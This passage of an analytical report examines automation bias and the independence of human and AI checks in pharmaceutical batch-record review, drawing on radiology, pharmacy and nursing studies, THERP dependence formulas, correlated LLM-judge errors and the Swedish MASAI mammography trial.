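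The prevalence effect also suggests that experiments with many planted errors overestimate how well people catch errors in practice. In the pharmacists' trial, 24% of the bottles contained the wrong drug, whereas Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5% in practice. The researchers needed the higher rate to collect enough data in an hour. A pharmacist who rejects 81% of wrong drugs in such a test might reject fewer when wrong drugs appear only a few times a week.

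### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The most obvious remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Pesapane and colleagues tested this by giving radiologists deliberately wrong recommendations either before or after they read the image. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they read the image first, they changed a correct reading to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases. These figures measure slightly different things, but there is no sign in them that judging first offered much protection.

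Pesapane still recommends it in a later opinion piece. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* calls it the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. His own trial supports that advice only weakly.

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two other experiments, which had opposite results. In one, by Yin and colleagues, physicians engaged more deeply with AI advice and diagnosed more accurately when they saw it after making their own judgement. In the other, by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's answer first. Radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds, even when the AI could have corrected them.

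Reluctance to change one's mind is a disadvantage when the AI is right but useful when it has missed something. Most of these experiments average the two cases, so they don't establish how well judging first would protect against errors the AI missed. In the hold-time example, a reviewer who worked through the batch record first would already have calculated a wait of 25 hours and 45 minutes. An AI report of "no discrepancies" would offer no other explanation for that figure. Judging first might therefore work better for items the AI has cleared than it did for wrong diagnoses, but this is untested. Reviewers might also search less carefully the first time if they know that software will check the record afterwards.

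Kim and colleagues tested a version in which the AI stayed silent unless it disagreed with the pharmacist, but they measured trust, not accuracy. When the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had correctly accepted a drug, trust fell by about 18 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 16 points when the same kind of wrong advice was visible from the start. Frequent false challenges could lead reviewers to ignore the correct ones.

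### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations had mixed results. In the trial by Pesapane and colleagues, heat maps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, to 17.8% when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second, AuntMinnieEurope reports. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the harm, according to *AI Consilium*'s summary of their experiment.

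*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reported that explanations improved people's performance in an experiment on inspecting electronic products for defects. This is encouraging for vial inspection, where a person can also look at the spot the AI highlights and see whether there is a defect.

These results fit Fok's argument that an explanation helps if it lets a person verify the answer. A heat map on an image can do that, but a citation can do so only if the physician reads it. Neither helps much when the AI misses an error, because it can't highlight or cite a problem it hasn't detected.

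A confidence score can at least show that an AI approval is doubtful. The pharmacists who saw probabilities became more cautious overall and rejected more bottles, including some correct ones that the AI had approved. Lester and colleagues consider the extra checks worthwhile because they prevent patients from receiving the wrong drug.

### Warnings, training and accountability

A specific warning helped physicians in a recent randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

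Three other language models rated the recommendation, and their ratings set the colour of the traffic light. The physicians therefore received new evidence about each case as well as a reminder to be careful, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. In a batch review, the usefulness of such a light would depend on whether the other models could detect what the first one had missed. The experiments by Fox and colleagues on missing facts give reason to doubt that they could.

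Every participant in the trial in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, but training alone did not prevent the harm. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect. Experience helped somewhat in the radiology studies. In the standard AI-first cases in the study by Pesapane and colleagues, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. A site's senior reviewers may therefore also follow wrong advice.

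There is less evidence on accountability. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society that published his study, that people who feel accountable for their own decisions may be less prone to automation bias, but his experiment did not test this. The gap matters for drug manufacturing, where companies and regulators rely heavily on personal responsibility.

### From hospitals to drug manufacturers

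Quality reviewers differ from the people in these experiments in ways that should help them. They can check against the approved master record. A full batch review can take hours, while the pharmacists made each decision in about five to nine seconds and the mammography readers in about half a minute. A reviewer can also ask the laboratory for the raw data or question the operator, while most randomised trials of language models have used fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out.

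The extra time won't help if a site uses AI to shorten its reviews. A long record is also harder to check than a photograph, and the review that describes the study of 223 professionals reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. If so, people would probably defer to AI more about a missed hold time split across two pages than about a wrong pill on a screen.

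Physicians and pharmacists, like people who make pharmaceutical quality decisions, are legally responsible for their mistakes at work, so personal liability does little to distinguish the two groups. In the experiments, however, nobody could harm a patient or lose a licence, and people may take more care when their mistakes can have these consequences.

One trial in real clinics found less influence than the laboratory studies suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's report on a patient with the notes of those who had not, and found no detectable difference in the physicians' decisions. The trial checked whether physicians copied AI output in general and did not plant errors, so it doesn't show what happens when the output is wrong.

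Real AI systems also make fewer errors than those in the experiments. Lester and colleagues lowered their model's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes. A more accurate system does less harm overall, but gives its users fewer reasons to doubt it. A clean report will therefore probably make some quality reviewers miss errors they would otherwise have found, though nobody has measured how often.

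Kim and colleagues told their pharmacists after every bottle whether the AI had been right, and trust fell sharply after each error. Batch reviewers rarely learn whether the AI was right about the pages it cleared, so their trust in clean reports can keep growing even if some of those reports are wrong.

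## What makes a second check independent?

A second check can be called independent because of whom the reviewer answers to, what the reviewer knew before checking, or whether the reviewer and the AI tend to miss the same errors. A reviewer who trusts the AI when it reports no problems may still count as independent in one of these senses.

Reviewers have organisational independence if they do not answer to the people whose work they judge. A quality unit, for example, has this independence if production managers cannot override its legal authority to reject a batch. Informational independence means that the reviewer reaches a judgement without knowing the first result, as when two people each calculate a yield from the raw weights before comparing answers. Statistical independence means that the reviewer is no more likely to miss an error when the AI has missed it.

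A quality unit can have organisational independence but lack the other two kinds of independence. For example, a reviewer may report to the head of quality, so nobody in production can make her sign. But if the screen shows "112 pages checked, no discrepancies" when she opens a batch record, she knows the AI's result before she has read a page. If that leads her to skim, she will miss many of the errors that the AI missed.

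Organisational independence prevents a different failure, in which a reviewer finds a problem and signs anyway because a manager wants the batch shipped. It doesn't help her find a problem that nobody has noticed.

Informational independence helps with statistical independence but does not guarantee it. Two checkers who have never seen each other's results can both misread the same smudged entry. Nor is it necessary, since a disciplined reviewer might see the clean report, still redo every calculation from the original records, and miss no more errors than usual. How many errors get past both checkers depends on statistical independence, which is the hardest of the three to confirm because organisation charts and login records don't show it.

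### How dependence changes the number of missed errors

Suppose a set of batch records contains 1,000 errors. The AI misses 10% of them, or 100, and a person working alone also misses 10%. If the person's misses are unrelated to the AI's, the person will catch 90 of those 100, leaving 10 errors, or 1% of the total, that get past both.

That figure comes from multiplying 10% by 10%, which is valid only if the two failures are statistically independent. In the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Swain and Guttmann call it "most unusual" for one person's check of another's work to be fully independent. They define five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that a second task fails after a first one has failed.

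In the table, N is the person's miss rate when working alone, here 10%.

| Dependence | Person's miss rate on errors the AI missed | Result for N = 10% | Share of all errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give the same formulas from the final 1983 edition, and the results match a table in the 1980 draft. They also show that all five formulas are versions of one, in which the second checker automatically misses a fixed share of the errors the first checker missed, and misses the rest at the usual rate. The share is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Under high dependence, the person automatically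 misses 50 of the AI's 100 missed errors, plus 10% of the other 50, for a total of 55.

Better reviewers therefore can't make up for strong dependence. Suppose training cuts the person's own miss rate from 10% to 1%. Under zero dependence, the share of errors that both checks miss falls from 1% to 0.1%. Under high dependence, it falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, because the person misses half of the errors that got past the first check regardless of skill.

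Experiments in which people checked images with AI give a rough estimate of this share. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical mammography reader in the study by Taib and colleagues missed 29% without AI and 61% with it. This gives a share of (61 − 29) ÷ (100 − 29), or about 45%, which is close to high dependence. The pharmacists who saw the simple display missed 18.8% of the wrongly approved drugs on their own and 23.3% with AI, which gives about 6%, close to low dependence. Both estimates share the weaknesses of these small experiments.

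### How far the formulas can be trusted

Swain and Guttmann chose the percentages by judgement and called them interim values. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint failures look unrealistically rare. They also rejected dividing the range into roughly equal quarters because that left too large a gap between zero and low dependence. They settled on values that gave believable answers for nuclear plants, and advised analysts to use real data wherever it existed.

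Few analysts seem to have had such data. According to Yang and Park, the field has used the equations unchanged for more than four decades, although the original values had no documented technical basis. They tried to replace those values using errors that students made while starting up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of steps, the share of errors that carried over from the first step to the second ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials in which both steps failed only once or twice, and the steps were consecutive actions by one operator, not a check of someone else's work. The results are preliminary, but they don't support the idea that a single percentage fits most situations.

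Swain and Guttmann's advice on what increases dependence is probably more useful to a drug manufacturer than their percentages. Dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time or space, when they are closely related, and when the two people have similar status, training and responsibilities. A checker who believes that the first worker is reliable expects the work to be correct, and will often miss an error even when it is clearly visible.

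They estimated that a routine checker with a written list misses about 10% of another person's errors, with a plausible range from 5% to 50%, and that a checker without a list misses about 20%. They based these figures on studies of industrial inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects, and on their own experience in weapons production. When several people check the same routine task in turn, analysts should assume high dependence among them and count no more than two checkers. By this reasoning, a third checker's signature on a batch record would not raise the record's estimated reliability.

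In 2021, the NRC published a newer model of how a first failure changes the context of the next action. It suits AI review well because when the AI misses an error, it also changes the reviewer's working conditions. The screen shows no open items, and the manager may have allowed 15 minutes instead of two hours.

### What happened when nurses checked each other's work

The evidence on human double checks comes mostly from hospitals, where a second nurse often checks a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, neither nurse tells the other what to expect, whereas in a primed check the first nurse shares details such as the name of the drug and the second confirms them.

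In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. For most medicines, hospital policy required an independent check and described it step by step. Of the 3,563 doses that required an independent check, 36 (1%) received one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed check, and the remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

The mandatory checks had no detectable benefit. The observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without a complete one. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so most of these errors were not necessarily dangerous. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher.

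Optional checks had better results. Nurses requested a second check for 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require one, and these doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the others. Almost all of these checks were also primed, so a check can apparently be useful without being independent, perhaps because nurses pay more attention when they have a reason to request one. But the nurses chose which doses to have checked, and those doses may have differed in other ways.

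The study shows that a hospital can have a detailed policy on independence and second-check nearly every dose, yet do almost no independent checking. Only 43 of the 5,140 doses received an independent check, so the study can't show whether such checks work.

Two comparisons of double and single checks found some benefit. In a randomised simulation with 43 pairs of intensive care and emergency nurses, 33% of the pairs who double-checked found planted errors, compared with 9% of the pairs assigned to a single check. The background to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study with 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines after double checks and 2.98 after single ones, a difference that the researchers doubted mattered clinically. If the two groups of medicines were otherwise alike, the second nurse caught about 29% of the errors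 that a single check let through, whereas an independent checker with a 10% miss rate would have caught 90%.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of how well nurses follow double-checking rules, ten on what affects adherence and four on ways to improve it. Reasons for not following the rules included interruptions, heavy workloads, having no second nurse available, and believing the check was unnecessary. They also cite earlier findings that two checkers may each leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. They say high-quality evidence that double checks improve patients' outcomes is still lacking, partly because researchers often count a documented second check as a real one.

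Observation on the wards helps explain the gap between signing and checking. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's units where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, and primed checks had developed to satisfy that rule. The researchers called the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole check for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted hazards, participants carried out a median of one of the seven double-check items.

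Batch reviewers have some advantages over these nurses. They usually work after production has finished, away from the factory floor, and with no patient waiting. But a system that shows the AI report before the record primes the reviewer every time, much as the first nurse primes the second by naming the drug. A reviewer who sees the same product each week may also reason like the nurse with the unchanged dose.

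### Shared data and shared instructions

Hiding the AI's finding from the reviewer does not make the check independent if both rely on the same faulty data. In an invented example, a recipe calls for 18.2 kg of an ingredient, but the operator adds 13.2 kg and writes a 3 that looks like an 8. Software reads the page and records 18.2 in a table. The AI compares this with the recipe and finds no problem. The reviewer, who hasn't seen the AI's finding, checks the same table and also finds no problem.

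For this error the dependence is complete, because a reviewer who sees only the table could not catch it, however careful they were. Opening the scanned page might not help either, because the handwriting is misleading, but the printout from the scale would show the correct value. Swain and Guttmann use a similar example, in which a taxpayer misreads their own 3 as an 8 when adding up a column and again when checking the sum.

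If half of the AI's misses came from faulty extraction, a reviewer who used the same table would miss all of those and 10% of the rest. The AI and the reviewer would both miss 5.5% of all errors, the same as under high dependence, even though the reviewer never saw what the AI reported.

In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician calibrates three devices with the same test equipment. If each calibration had an independent 1-in-100 chance of error, all three would be wrong about once in a million times. But the technician also has a 1-in-100 chance of setting up the test equipment incorrectly, which would throw off all three. Swain and Guttmann assumed that nine times in ten the technician would become suspicious when the second device also seemed to need adjustment. All three devices would then be wrong about once in 1,000 times, a thousand times as often as if the errors were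 independent. Similarly, if the AI check, the yield calculation and the reviewer's screen all use the same extracted data, an extraction error could affect all three.

A reviewer who wrote the AI's instructions can pass on a misunderstanding in the same way. Suppose a procedure requires filtration "within 24 hours of mixing". The limit is meant to run from the start of mixing, but the reviewer thinks it runs from the end and instructs the AI accordingly. Mixing lasts from 10:00 to 14:20, and filtration begins at 12:00 the next day, 26 hours after mixing started. The AI calculates a wait of 21 hours and 40 minutes and clears the batch. The reviewer then redoes the calculation from the original pages without looking at the AI's result, gets the same wrong answer, and signs.

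Swain and Guttmann treat repeated arithmetic as essentially independent if the same person redoes it 24 hours later without looking at the first attempt, because they will have forgotten the details. For an ambiguous instruction, they would assume high or complete dependence even after a day, because the reader will probably interpret it the same way again.

People who write AI instructions may still be useful in some reviews. They know what they didn't ask the software to check, so they may be the best people to look for errors it missed for that reason. But a colleague who reads the approved procedure afresh is more likely to notice that the instructions are wrong. The colleague is less likely to notice if both people learned the same interpretation in the same training course.

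### Pages that are hard for everyone

A person and a machine can also fail together because some errors are hard to find, even when they have separate data and instructions and don't know each other's results. In an appendix to the handbook, the statistician R. G. Easterling distinguishes this common-cause dependence from direct dependence, in which one result influences the other. He calculates common-cause dependence by finding the chance of a joint failure under each set of conditions and then averaging over the conditions.

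Suppose 900 of the 1,000 errors are on clear pages and 100 are on difficult ones, with crossed-out figures and notes in the margin. The AI and the person each miss 5% of the errors on clear pages and 55% on difficult pages. Within each group, their misses are unrelated.

| Pages | Errors | AI misses | Person misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 45 | 45 | About 2 |
| Difficult | 100 | 55 | 55 | About 30 |
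| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | About 33 |

Each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss about 3.3%, more than three times the 1% a site would get by multiplying the two rates. Almost all the joint misses are on the difficult pages. The estimates from the mammography and pharmacy experiments don't include this effect, because they compare people's performance with and without AI on the same hard cases.

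A person and an AI may also tend to miss different errors. For example, a person may easily read a crossed-out figure that the software misreads, while the software reliably detects a changed date that a tired person overlooks. Suppose the AI has trouble with one group of 100 errors and the person with a different group of 100, at the same rates as before. Together they would miss about 0.75% of all errors, slightly fewer than two unrelated checkers would. This possibility is one of the better arguments for pairing a person with a machine. Swain and Guttmann considered only positive dependence, so their formulas leave it out.

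### A second AI as the checker

A second AI system checking the first wouldn't get tired or defer to a senior colleague, and a site could easily hide the first result from it. But language models make many of the same mistakes, so the second system could miss the first one's errors.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often ten AI judges were wrong about the same cases. The average correlation between any two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They conclude that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, which matches the standard formula for equally correlated judges, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21). With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

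In up to 28% of the comparisons studied, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

Buying the second system from another company only partly helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more correlated when the models share a developer or a base architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. A site that upgrades both of its systems could therefore find that each misses fewer errors, but that a larger share of the remaining misses are common to both. The study measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, which isn't quite the same as two models overlooking the same entry.

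Using a different type of system may not make the second check independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models", from different vendors, that also grade work against written criteria. The two types of judge made correlated errors. Even when set to high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers could not tell whether the overlap came from shared training, from overly literal reading of the criteria, or from cases on which human graders also disagreed, which would be the difficult-page problem again.

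None of these experiments used batch records. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested were also much worse at detecting missing facts than false ones, so a second model could miss the same unrecorded step as the first. A conventional program that subtracts one time from another would probably fail in different ways from a language model, but it would catch only the errors that someone had written a rule for.

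A second AI could still be worth having. If two systems each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.21, about 2.9% of errors will get past both. That is more than the 1% expected with independent checkers, but less than the 5.5% that would get past one AI system and a person whose review depends heavily on its report.

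## May the AI's result ever decide how much a person checks?

When a site uses AI flags to decide how thorough a review should be, its reviewers will miss many of the errors the AI misses. The site may still catch more errors than one where people read everything, because a full reading takes hours and tired readers overlook things. Supporters of this approach argue that people should spend their limited time where errors are most likely.

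### The case for following the flags

In the earlier example of 10,000 entries with 100 errors, the AI flagged 80 of the errors along with 120 correct entries. Suppose the reviewers have time to examine 500 entries properly and recognise every error among them. If they choose entries at random, they will find about 5 errors. If they examine the 200 flagged entries and then 300 cleared ones, they will find about 80.

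The reviewers could instead skim all 10,000 entries. If skimming catches half the errors, they will find 50, fewer than 80. A slower reading would catch more, but Swain and Guttmann estimate that even a routine checker with a written list misses about 10% of errors.

Drapeau (2026) writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. A company that says full human review is safer may therefore have no figures to support its claim. Bhandari writes in Pharmaceutical Online that most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

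### Whether review may shrink as a tool proves reliable

The FDA's demand that a person review "any output" from an AI agent would remove much of the saving companies hope for. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review therefore asked whether a "reasonable basis" standard could let people review less as a tool proves reliable. They suggest that this could encourage innovation, and that the FDA could assess tools through a voluntary programme like the one it runs for drug development tools. Manufacturers would then not each have to validate the same software.

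According to an interviewer in Cell & Gene (2026), many comments on Europe's Annex 22 asked for a risk-based approach to such models instead of an outright ban. EMA also reports that the consultation suggested support for enabling generative AI.

Drapeau supports this approach by pointing out that drug manufacturers already control variable processes. Potency tests that use living cells give varying results, and so do people, but companies manage both through procedures, acceptance criteria and monitoring. He proposes testing the person and the AI together, in the same way that a media fill tests a whole filling operation. In a media fill, operators run the filling process with a growth medium in place of the medicine so that any contamination will show, and the people, equipment and room pass or fail together.

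Drapeau finds that, under clauses 3.3 and 10.5 of the draft annex, a site needs more assurance about the person when it has less assurance about the model. The lawyers ask about the opposite case, whether the person may do less work when the site has more assurance about the model.

A site can use an AI's performance in tests to decide how much people check, without letting the AI's result for an individual batch change that amount. For example, if tests show that a system catches nearly every arithmetic error in batch records but often overlooks missing signatures, the site could stop asking people to redo the arithmetic and have them check the signatures in every batch. People would do less work, but a batch with no flags would still get the same minimum review as a batch with ten. It is unresolved whether US law would accept this smaller review for production records under § 211.192.

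Evidence of reliability also goes out of date. Drapeau argues that a reviewer is qualified only for a particular system, version and use, and that a change to any of them requires a reassessment. A vendor that hosts the model may change the software on its own schedule, and the manufacturer may not be able to tell. Having an outside body approve the tool would not solve every problem either. In Bhandari's account of the packaging site, the software had not changed, but the site's deviations differed from those in the software's training data.

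If review shrinks until nobody reads cleared pages, the site also stops producing the evidence that justified the reduction.

### Precedents in batch records and visual inspection

Manufacturers that review electronic records by exception already let automated results direct reviewers' attention. The MHRA's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) accepts exception reports as a way to review audit trails if the company has validated the search tool and decided beforehand which data or actions count as abnormal. Reviewers also need enough knowledge and system access to examine the audit trails and raw data directly.

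These conditions suit software that applies written rules, because a clean report from such software means that every recorded value was within its limit. A learned model has no such list of rules, so a company that used one would have difficulty defining abnormal data in advance, as the conditions require.

Exception reports are therefore a limited precedent for contingent review. The MHRA's passage concerns audit trails, so a company that wants to review whole batch records this way has to justify doing so itself.

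Automated visual inspection offers a different precedent. Under Annex 1, the EU guideline on sterile medicines, a manufacturer must inspect each filled container of an injectable medicine. It may use a machine that it has shown to detect known defects at least as well as manual inspection. Staff must test the machine with representative defects before it starts and at intervals during the batch.

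After the machine sorts the units, inspectors commonly examine a random sample of those it accepted. For the earlier batch of 20,000 vials, a common plan from the ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 sampling standard calls for a sample of 315. At a quality level often used for visible particles, the batch passes if no more than five of the sampled vials are defective. The sample size depends on the batch size, so an excellent result from the machine doesn't reduce it.

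The sample protects well against a broad failure but poorly against occasional misses. If 3% of the accepted vials were defective, the batch would pass only about 9% of the time. If 1% (200 vials) were defective, it would pass about 90% of the time. The main protection against occasional misses is the earlier evidence that the machine detects defects as well as people do. A site copying this arrangement for batch records would need equivalent evidence about its AI and its reviewers, which Drapeau says few sites have.

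### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence from outside the industry comes from breast cancer screening. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to double reading without AI, the standard in European screening programmes.

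In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a procedure in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Examinations that the AI failed to score got the standard double reading.

Readers saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers first examined the images without these marks. In the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

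The detection and workload results in the table come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The last two rows come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
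| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Some are new, and others were visible at the screening but missed. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI-supported group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval was just within that limit.

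Every examination still had at least one human reader, and the published totals are consistent with this. The 53,043 women account for one reading each, and the 3,800 examinations with a score of 10 and the 368 without a score each needed a second. Each of the 2,023 consensus meetings, in which two radiologists reassessed a difficult case, adds two more. The total is 61,257 readings, nine more than the trial reported.

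MASAI therefore supports a lighter review of low-risk cases only if at least one person reads every case in full. In drug manufacturing, this would mean that one person reads every batch record in full, and the AI's result would determine whether a second person reads it too. A factory where reviewers open only the flagged pages does not meet this minimum, because nobody reads the whole record.

### How much the single reading contributed

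In the low-risk group, the single reading found very few cancers for the time it took. Lång and colleagues report on roughly the first 80,000 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening. Among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one in 5,000. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, this is about 100 hours of work per cancer. Among examinations with a score of 10, two radiologists found a cancer for roughly every half hour of combined reading.

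If nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, the programme would have avoided about two-thirds of its remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers it detected. A supporter of review by exception could reasonably argue that the hours would do more good elsewhere. But the six include only the cancers that readers found, and the readers, who knew the scores were low, may have missed others.

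The researchers showed radiologists the score because they expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. It is still unknown whether low scores also led radiologists to miss cancers. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Lång's team is running the same AI on the control group's images to compare how radiologists performed on low-risk and high-risk examinations with and without it. The team is also examining which interval cancers were visible in hindsight.

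The trial also combined two uses of AI, so it can't show that removing the second reader was harmless in itself. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The AI's marks and scores may have helped radiologists find more cancers than the programme missed by doing fewer second readings. If so, two readers with the AI might have found even more.

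MASAI used one AI product and one type of mammography machine, and nearly all of its radiologists had years of experience. Lång and colleagues also warn that evidence of safety could lead people to over-rely on AI, which would make the results less favourable over time.

### A rule that AI may only add checks

One compromise is to let an AI finding add checks to a fixed minimum review but never remove any. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, tested a version of this. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case with an AI score above a set level went to a consensus discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this arrangement did better than conventional reading.

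In the cold-room example, such a rule would make the temperature log part of every investigation of an open door. If the AI rated the event as high-risk, the site would also open a full investigation. If the AI rated it as minor, someone would still retrieve the log and find that the room had exceeded its temperature limit. Clause 9.2 of draft Annex 22 is similar, since a low confidence score can add a human check but a high score does not remove one.

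The rule offers little protection if the minimum is too small. The AI in MASAI appears to break the rule if the minimum is two readers, because it removed one from about 92% of examinations, but appears to follow it if the minimum is one, because it added a second for about 7%. A drug manufacturer could likewise cut its minimum to looking at the title page and then claim that its AI only adds checks. The manufacturer has to justify the minimum separately, based on the consequences of an error and the evidence about which errors people and the AI each catch.

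The main objection is that if reviewers have the same two hours whatever the AI reports, each extra check of a flagged page leaves less time for the cleared pages. The procedure still lists every check, but people perform them faster. This can happen within a single image, as it did with the radiologists who spent more time on flagged areas and less on the rest of the breast.

An invented example shows how much it can matter. A batch record has 120 pages, ten of which contain an error (far more than a real record should). The reviewer has 120 minutes, and each flag takes four extra minutes to resolve. On unflagged pages, the reviewer finds 70% of errors with 60 seconds per page, 55% with 40 seconds and 15% with 10 seconds. A selective AI flags ten pages, of which eight contain errors, while a noisy AI flags 25, of which four do. The reviewer confirms every correct flag.

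| Arrangement | Seconds per page for the ordinary reading | Errors found out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 7.0 |
| Selective AI, no extra time | 40 | 9.1 |
| Selective AI, 40 extra minutes | 60 | 9.4 |
| Noisy AI, no extra time | 10 | 4.9 |
| Noisy AI, 100 extra minutes | 60 | 8.2 |

With the selective AI, the lost reading time has little effect, and the reviewer finds more errors than without AI. With the noisy AI, the reviewer spends so much time on false alarms that they find fewer errors than without AI. The example leaves out any effect of the AI on the reviewer's attention, which would make every arrangement with AI somewhat worse.

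The objection shows that a minimum review needs its own protected time as well as a list of checks. Work on flags must get extra time, so a batch with many flags needs more staff or a later release date. A site that can't add staff or delay release would do better to reduce false alarms before it relies on the rule.

The site can drop a task from the minimum for all batches once it has good test evidence that the AI performs the task almost perfectly, as in the arithmetic example. Critics could also object that the rule wastes time on such tasks, but it prevents only reductions that depend on what the AI reported about the batch in question.

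### Why batch records are a harder case

A site can test a fixed rule more completely than a learned model. To test a 24-hour hold limit, a programmer can enter a wait of exactly 24 hours and one of 24 hours and a minute. If the software handles both correctly, the same code will flag a wait of 25 hours and 45 minutes in any record, provided it receives the right times. A learned model may find that wait in one record and miss it in another with a different layout or an unusual comment. The site needs many varied examples to estimate how often the model misses a long wait, and it can't test every combination of layout and comment.

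Fixed rules also miss some errors, such as a wrong weight that is still within the limits or a problem that nobody thought to write a rule for. A learned model may be better at catching these. It makes sense to let rules replace the human checks they cover completely, and to have a person or a model look for the remaining errors.

Mammography also allows a kind of follow-up that batch review does not. Swedish researchers could follow the women for at least two years and use a cancer registry to identify cancers that the screening had not found. The rates in the MASAI report correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the control group. Researchers can use these cases to test whether less human reading led to more missed cancers.

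A drug manufacturer has no comparable registry of missed errors, and many missed errors never lead to a complaint. A low complaint rate after a site reduces its review would therefore be weak evidence that the reduction was safe. The MASAI trial had a registry and over 100,000 women, and its main result still came within two percentage points of its limit.

The two settings also differ in how many people a mistake can affect and whether a later check may catch it. A missed cancer harms one woman, and her next screening may find it if it grows slowly. An error in the record of a 20,000-vial batch can affect thousands of people, and the batch normally gets only one review before release.

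A batch reviewer can check against the approved master record, which makes some checks shorter and more exact than a radiologist's reading of a whole image. But the master record does not show whether an operator entered a false value that meets its requirements, so a short list of checks still misses some errors.

### When each position holds

Letting the AI's flags decide what a person checks makes most sense when a clean result has a definite meaning, as it does for a validated rule that covers the whole check. It can also be reasonable with a learned model if errors have minor consequences or another control will reliably catch them. For example, an AI could select which of a site's meeting summaries an editor reads closely. In each case, the site still needs evidence about the items that nobody opens.

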